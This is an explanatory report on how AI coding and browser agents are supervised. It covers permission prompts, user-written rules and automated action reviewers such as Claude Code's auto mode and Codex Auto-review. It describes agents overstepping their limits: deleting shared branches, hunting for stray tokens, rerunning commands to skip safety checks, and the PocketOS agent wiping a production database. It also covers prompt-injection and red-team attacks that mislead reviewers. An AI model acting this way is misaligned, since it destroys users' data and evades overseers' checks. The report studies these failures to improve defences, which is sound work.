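The size of the decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who clicks without reading gets through more prompts, which could have put more careless testers in the late group. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when each tester saw the command.

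Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to explain why it was making its own reviewer the default. It doesn't list the commands. It also doesn't say how often the reviewer would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects either, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but pointed out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through.

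Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work or habits may explain part of the gap.

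### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

The approval rate can't show which explanation is right. If 5 out of 1,000 prompts are harmful, a user who reads every prompt and refuses those five approves 99.5% of them, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. To measure attention, a researcher has to know which prompts should be refused, and can do so by planting a dangerous command.

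By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch harm, but it suggests that many of them read the plans.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts:

- By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (text commands to the operating system) run without a prompt.
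- Anthropic puts the share who allow every shell command at 5%. Another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much.
- 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

The experiment's figure of 13.6% therefore applies only to people who saw the prompt. A user in bypass mode would not have seen it and so could not have refused.

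### Why users' own rules gave less protection

Users could set rules in advance instead of answering prompts one at a time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, an airport trip and follow-up tasks.

The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Participants had one of three arrangements:

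- With per-action approval, 34 people decided on all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. All seven cases of overreach were among the ten. This group had 44 people.
- With standing rules, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories before the day began. The categories were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

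| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review. The difference from automated review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added some people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

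The main reason is that participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". Only 10 rules said "allow" and 16 said "never". An "ask" rule doesn't decide anything in advance, so most decisions came back to the user during the day:

| Rule | Overreach that went ahead | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | 31 |

Users personally approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead. Yan's experiment can't show why people with standing rules approved more of these prompts than the other groups. People with standing rules may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the serious cases, but nobody tested that.

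The choices about private information were especially harmful. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked it all without interfering with the task. But participants didn't know which actions the agent would propose, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Yan warns against presenting "ask" as a cautious middle option, because it only postpones the decision until a moment when people often say yes. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three arrangements, including the one that protected them least.

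Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. For example, the agent offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Among people who saw that prompt, 88% approved it under per-action approval, as did all 31 under standing rules. Excluding the call, the overall approval rates for overreach fall to 32% under per-action approval, 40% under automated review and 61% under standing rules.

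The approvals for reading private messages are harder to excuse. The approval rate ranged from 35% under per-action approval to 74% under standing rules. However, participants might have been stricter in real life, because their own messages were never at risk.

In the automated-review group, a second model referred every case of overreach to the participants, who approved almost half of them. A reviewing model that refers doubtful actions to the user stops only the ones the user rejects.

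### Why prompts are hard to judge

Even an attentive user can make the wrong decision if the approval prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to either. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A few involved both.

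These reports can't establish how often such failures happen, because nobody files a report when a prompt works, but they help explain what goes wrong. A permission prompt usually shows the command an agent wants to run, not what the command will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. If that code reads a private key, the user has authorised this without seeing any mention of a key.

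A longer command may contain more information and still be hard to understand. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a script that also checked for errors and verified the result. Some of its commands were 330 characters long. The option to stop asking for approval didn't help much, because it covered either every edit of that kind or one long command that would never come up again.

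Software practitioners describe similar problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who use agents at work and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another had stopped caring after many similar requests.

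More than three quarters of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, but it works only if the prompt shows that the action is unusual, and a request to run a setup script that also deletes files doesn't look like a request to delete.

People may also overstate their ability to catch harmful actions. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attack had compromised, on tasks such as choosing a job candidate. Three quarters of them felt confident that they could spot the risks of AI, but only 8.6% noticed an attack. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly reports that 36 people who did programming tasks with an agent were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Neither experiment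 focused on permission prompts, but both give reason to doubt that people who say they read carefully would catch a harmful action.

When Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners what they wanted, 57.9% chose a lasting record of the agent's actions, 56.1% chose finer control over permissions or resources, and 45.8% wanted to see which resources the agent had accessed. Interviewees also cared about whether they could undo an action, and Salerno and colleagues recommend including this information in the prompt.

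Showing users more text is unlikely to help, since 42.1% of respondents already skip some of the agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns permissions from past approvals. A user who clicks "allow" 20 times may be tired or in a hurry, and the software could wrongly treat those approvals as a lasting preference.

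### Which changes the evidence supports

The best experimental evidence is for prompts that explain an action's effects. The main example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which the agent later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

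The experiment had 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six harmless and six harmful requests using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
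| The same information, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing information. Adding the statement of the combined effect may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in its favour (95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better). When the harm depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests both with and without the statement.

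Half of the requests were harmful, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than users normally have. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when harmful requests are rare. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

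Supervision can still work when people see an agent doing something odd. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example into accepting something they don't want. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. They often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they also focused on the path the agent chose and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

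Detailed prompts take time, which is a good reason to have fewer of them. At the 33 seconds per decision in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, five prompts would take less than three minutes, but 50 would take nearly 28, which few users would accept for long.

Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough, however. In Yan's study, participants with standing rules saw 40% fewer prompts than those who approved every action, but they let more overreach through. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use a computer, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected how well they corrected them. The evidence therefore favours removing a prompt when a firm rule can decide whether to allow the action or when the user can safely undo it later.

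Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes to files until the user has reviewed them together at the end. It asks the user beforehand only about access that the user hasn't already allowed or forbidden, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a disclosure. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and its success rate was about the same.

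In 11 other tasks, an ordinary command secretly damaged files. After YoloFS listed the changes, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job, but the original files were still intact and the changes were waiting for review. A program stood in for the user, so the tests don't show whether a person would have caught those three. The method doesn't cover emails or payments, which take effect outside the file system.

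The evidence for reviewing plans is promising but less direct. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers already start overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan its work. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming once at the end. But these findings concern habits and preferences. An experiment like Anthropic's, with the harmful step planted in a plan instead of a prompt, would test whether people catch more harm when they review plans.

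*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes making such reviews less passive by having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Someone booking a hotel could first write down which websites and accounts the task should involve, then compare that list with the agent's plan. An unexpected step, such as forwarding mail, would then be easier to notice.

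## Can a second model approve actions in the user's place?

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves or blocks most of the actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. This action reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's 1,053 testers did, but it also has to allow harmless work and handle requests whose limits are unclear.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic described the design in March 2026. Software first sorts each tool call into one of three tiers:

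1. Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow, runs without review. Auto mode suspends rules that would let almost any command through, such as one that allows every Python program.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Reviewing them would slow down routine coding, and developers can usually undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of files.
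3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes outside the project folder.

The reviewer starts with a quick yes-or-no check and has instructions to block if in doubt. If the action passes, it runs. If not, the reviewer looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the quick check, so auto mode spends time and money on reasoning only for the few that look suspicious.

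The reviewer has more than 20 rules on what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security or skipping a required check. It has to judge what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer assesses the script. It also has to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work in a code project), for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

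When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user, or ends the session if no user is available.

### What the reviewer can see

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning or other messages, because these could mislead it, for example with a false claim that the user had already approved something. It doesn't see tool results either, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a website, the reviewer doesn't see the file, but it does see that the agent is trying to send passwords and that the user didn't ask it to.

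Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it do worse on a set of overreaching actions. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had clearly requested.

A reviewer that can't see tool results also can't see where a value came from. In the hotel booking, it would see a payment of €480 to an account number, but not the email that supplied the number. It could block the agent from forwarding the passport scan, because that has nothing to do with the request, but it couldn't tell whether the account belonged to hotel B or to the attacker.

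Google limits the second model's input even further in Chrome's browser agent. The User Alignment Critic checks each proposed action against the user's goal and, as Parker explains, receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content. A malicious page therefore can't pass instructions directly to the critic. If the critic rejects an action, the planning model gets feedback and can try again, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures.

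Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox and must request approval for actions beyond it. Auto-review sends those requests to a separate Codex agent instead of the user. According to *Auto-review*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, this reviewer sees relevant tool results and can occasionally look things up itself.

| | Auto mode | Chrome's critic | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
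| Actions it reviews | Those outside the two exempt tiers | Each proposed browser action | Those that would otherwise need the user's approval |
| Sees the agent's visible messages | No | No | Yes |
| Sees what tools returned | No | No, only metadata about the action | Yes, where relevant |
| Repeated refusals | Auto mode asks the user | The planner can return control to the user | Codex stops the current turn |

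Auto-review could in principle check an account number against the email it came from, but the same email could contain text meant to mislead the reviewer. No published test compares the three designs on the same tasks, and Google has given no error rates for its critic.

### The March results

Anthropic tested auto mode on real tool calls from its own staff, on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

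| Measure | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most of the needless blocks but also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 harmless calls and 10 dangerous ones, and the March rates apply to both:

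```
Both checks:         10,000 × 0.004 = 40 needless blocks
                     10 × 0.17      = 1.7 dangerous actions missed

Quick check alone:   10,000 × 0.085 = 850 needless blocks
                     10 × 0.066     ≈ 0.7 dangerous actions missed
```

The slower check therefore avoids 810 needless blocks but lets through one more dangerous action. About 40 of the 48 remaining blocks would still stop something harmless. This is tolerable because a wrong block usually means the agent has to make one more attempt.

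In August, Anthropic passed on a claim that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and presented it as evidence that the reviewer is useful. By the same arithmetic, if the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Without knowing what the reviewer blocked, nobody can tell whether Gusto's figure reflects harmful actions prevented or false alarms.

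The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, or between one and three misses in the example. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

A month later, OpenAI reported results for Auto-review in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), including an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

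On synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The injection figure covers only running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious. Comparing the two companies' miss rates doesn't show whose reviewer is better, because Anthropic tested on real overreach and OpenAI used synthetic cases.

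### When the reviewer misreads consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent then tries a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The reviewer identifies the risk of lost work but treats the user's remark as permission. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved something similar earlier in the session.

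This is hard to fix because people rarely list everything they would allow. A reviewer that required users to mention every risky step explicitly would block much of the work they want. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no change that helped more than it hurt.

An outside measurement also suggests that the user's words strongly influence approval. *Ajar* (2026) made Claude Code propose particular tool calls and recorded whether auto mode allowed them. Auto mode blocked some calls when the instruction to make them was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, but it allowed every call tested when the same instruction was in the user's message.

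A second model can reasonably approve an action in the user's place if the user typed the instruction and understood it. But users also paste emails and web pages into their requests, as MiniScope assumes. If the second model can't tell pasted text from the user's own words, it could treat a stranger's sentence as the user's consent.

The user may also agree to a command without knowing what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases. A user asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool, and the tool also overwrote the project's source code. Another user asked for a database update that also deleted three tables. In the researchers' tests, auto mode allowed both commands because each was exactly what the user had requested.

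The researchers' remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the reviewer a short report of its effects. In the database case, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the reviewer to block the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update. Across the researchers' benchmark, the typical report was under one kilobyte and the typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without a report. The sandbox works for files and databases that software can copy, but a payment or an email would need a simulated service to receive it.

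### Why AmPermBench found far more misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave room for error. They wrote 128 of these requests, called AmPermBench, for four kinds of maintenance work. In one request, a user asks the agent to cancel an old computing job for ticket 4812. The system also lists similarly named jobs that belong to other tickets or other people, and the agent should leave those alone.

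The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with simulated systems and attempted 253 actions that would change something. A model then judged whether each action stayed within the request. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

| Task | Unsafe actions that auto mode allowed | Safe actions that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel old jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete old stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
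| Delete old code branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restart faulty services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All tasks | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Part of the gap between 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that never reached the reviewer. When the agent couldn't find the command it needed, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. That file was inside the project folder, so auto mode treated the change as routine coding. The agent made 93 such edits, and 51 were unsafe. Anthropic's argument that developers can undo project edits is weaker here because the file controlled a running system.

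Unseen edits don't explain the whole difference. Among the 160 actions that reached the reviewer, it allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%).

The tasks were also much harder to judge. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and counted any action on a forbidden one as unsafe, even in a low-risk test system. A command to cancel one job looks ordinary unless the reviewer knows who owns the job. The owner was listed in the tool results, which auto mode hides from the reviewer. The reviewer did somewhat better on requests that covered many targets, though the mix of tasks explains part of this.

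Ji and colleagues therefore warn against comparing their rate directly with Anthropic's. Their 81.0% comes from a stress test in which the agent often overstepped, while Anthropic's 52 cases came from everyday work. Neither figure is enough to predict how often a user will be harmed, because that also depends on how often the agent attempts something unsafe.

The results still count against auto mode on vague requests. Anthropic's March article gives "cancel my job" and "clean up old branches" as examples where the reviewer would block an agent that guessed too freely. In AmPermBench, the reviewer often failed to block such guesses on very similar tasks. Auto mode also added little protection overall, since the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with it and 29.7% with no permission checks.

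### Later tests of auto mode

The AmPermBench results date from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since then. In August, Anthropic published three more sets of results. For each set, it either ran the analysis itself or engaged the testers.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information. For example, the reviewer's input now includes which unsaved changes a command could discard and whether code is about to go to a public or private destination. This supplies some of the missing context without giving the reviewer everything the agent has read.

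The reviewer missed 12% of all Apollo's attacks before the changes and 7% after. Anthropic had used some of those attacks to improve the reviewer, so the results on the remaining attacks are more informative. Of these, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the earlier version missed 12% of the remaining attacks, the improved version missed about 8%. The improvement therefore seems real, though an attacker who studied the new version might find other gaps.

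Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Agent | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
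| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so the test is good evidence of their own resistance but provides very little evidence of how well auto mode works as a reviewer. It is more informative about Auto-review, which cut successful attacks on Codex by over two thirds. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so Codex's current attack success rate may differ.

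Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models or reviewers in the test. The retests of earlier defences showed that a perfect score against prepared attacks can disappear when the attacker adapts. Ten runs of one scenario also provide less evidence than ten different scenarios. Even with no successes in 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

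Willison describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second package before it runs the tests, and that second package steals data. The command looks like normal setup work, but the harm is in code the reviewer hasn't seen. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do damage.

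The third set of results compares flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity. The sessions came only from accounts whose holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the reported rates would mean about six harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and seven per 10,000 in auto mode. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates, so readers can't tell from these figures which mode leads to harm more often.

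### What users can still see and control

With manual approval, users can read a command before it runs. In auto mode, they normally find out about it afterwards, if they check the record, and they may never learn that the reviewer took a casual remark as permission.

Users can print auto mode's default rules, but Anthropic hasn't released the reviewer as a separate system. *Ajar* had to test it inside Claude Code, where the agent didn't always propose the call being studied. Ji and colleagues add that Anthropic may change the reviewer between versions, so outside results can soon go out of date. OpenAI has published Auto-review's code and default policy, which makes it easier to inspect. Its developers still found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of reviewer to ever give firm guarantees.

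Users of auto mode can keep some decisions for themselves. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, rules that forbid an action or require the user's approval take effect before the reviewer sees the action. A team could use such a rule to approve every release by hand. These rules work only for actions that software can recognise from the command, so they cannot enforce most of the written restrictions in Yan's study of CLAUDE.md files.

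In auto mode, there are also some actions that the reviewer is supposed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Users who want one of these have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This limits the damage from misread consent, because the user's consent makes no difference for these actions. The reviewer still has to recognise them.

Codex handles a disputed refusal more narrowly by letting the user select one refused action and approve a single retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer with a note of the user's approval. The reviewer can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that type of refusal.

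Google doesn't rely on the critic alone for serious actions. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) says that Chrome requires a person's approval before the agent finalises a contract, makes a payment or sends a mass email. Parker had earlier said only that the agent would try to pause. Chrome also keeps a visible log of the agent's steps, and the user can stop the agent or take over at any time.

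### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, Hall reported that day in *PSA* (2026). Users who had already set a different default kept it, though some saw a prompt to switch.

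The change has since spread. Anthropic's *Permission modes* states that from version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor in auto mode on every plan, unless a setting changes this. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before the change reached their organisations.

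A default matters more than an option because many people never change it. In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and said it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but new users now have to switch modes or add a rule to be asked to approve them.

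Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the August results cover only Claude Code. The exemption for project files relies on a developer being able to restore an earlier version, but restoring a file doesn't help a user whose assistant has sent a message to the wrong person.

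## What keeps an agent within its task when nobody is attacking it?

An assistant can message the wrong person even if nobody has tampered with anything it reads. In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and only one involves an attacker:

| Reason | What goes wrong | What a hotel assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | The agent understands the goal but takes a step the user wouldn't have approved | Add a paid breakfast |
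| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges what an action will affect | Cancel a colleague's booking that has a similar name |
| Prompt injection | Planted text redirects the agent | Pay the account in hotel C's hidden text |
| Misaligned model | The agent pursues a goal of its own | Book a hotel that serves that goal instead of the user's |

Anthropic calls overreach by agents "overeager behaviour". In March 2026 the company wrote that it was not seeing misaligned agents in practice, although it tests every model it releases for misalignment. It did see overreach and mistakes, which it recorded in an internal log.

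In one case adapted from that log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. A third agent met a login error and searched the machine's settings and configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for access.

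Anthropic says overreach is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile and looks like ordinary problem-solving. For example, if a user asks an agent to release software and the release command fails a safety check, the agent may finish the task by running the command again with an option that skips the check.

Anthropic concludes that the same defence, blocking the action, applies in all four cases. That is true of the last check before an action runs, but many earlier defences against injection don't help here. A detector, for instance, has no planted text to find.

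### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. The fullest account is by the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody had asked it to delete anything:

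1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It needed a token to do this, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
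4. It sent Railway a deletion request with that token. Railway's software carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds and erased the volume that held the production database, along with its backups. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

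6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that, according to both Crane and Railway, the data has since been restored. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and more than 30 hours later Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, says the company also keeps disaster backups at another site.

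Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken the rules it was given. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards from the session record and the question it was just asked.

If the explanation is right, the agent overreached by using a token meant for something else to delete a volume nobody had mentioned, and it was also wrong about which volume it was deleting. A correct guess would have saved the production database, but the agent would still have deleted something without permission.

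The written rules also had a gap. The agent quoted a rule that forbade destructive commands in git, the version control program, unless the user asked for them. A request to Railway isn't a git command, so software that enforced this rule exactly as written would have allowed the deletion.

### Which limits would have prevented the loss

| Limit | Likely effect on the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|
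| Written rules | None, since the agent already had them |
| Defences against injection | None, since there was no planted text |
| Approval by the user | Would have worked only if the user had recognised the volume, which the request identified by a string of characters |
| Action reviewer | Might have worked, since auto mode has a rule against searching for usable tokens, but it missed 17% of overreaching actions in Anthropic's test |
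| Sandbox | Would have worked if it had kept the agent from reading the file with the token or from connecting to Railway, which the task may have required |
| Policy for the request | Would have worked if it could inspect requests to Railway, and not only allow or forbid shell commands |
| Found token limited to staging | Should have worked, unless staging and production shared the volume |
| Delay before deletion becomes final | Would not have stopped the request, but Crane could have reversed it |

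Narrowing the agent's own credentials would have achieved little, because the agent used a token that PocketOS had never meant it to have. Least privilege has to cover every credential the agent can reach. PocketOS would have had to remove the token from the machine or limit it to managing domains.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been requesting narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token had the broadest access available, which he partly blames on a setup process that didn't make the choice clear.

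Both could be right about what matters to them. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the loss. But a token for managing the live service's domains has to work in production, and none of the limits Abdelwahab describes for such tokens restricts which operations they can perform, so even the narrowest token might have been able to delete the production volume. He mentions finer permissions only for Railway's OAuth system, which is designed for outside apps.

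A delay is simpler because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the mistake. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but not those deleted by requests sent directly from software. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee tells another customer who lost a volume on 13 April that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour period to these requests. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him plenty of time to undo the deletion.

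Abdelwahab says this issue can't happen again. That is true of the instant, permanent deletion, but an agent with a broad token could still take a service offline until somebody noticed. He also recommends connecting agents through Railway's Model Context Protocol server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But the server doesn't protect anyone if the agent can still reach Railway another way. By Abdelwahab's own account, the PocketOS agent skipped Railway's safeguards by sending its request to an older interface.

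### Unwanted actions on public websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, disclosed cases in which agents did things they shouldn't have on other people's websites, though no data was lost. It sorts the cases into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to avoid limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

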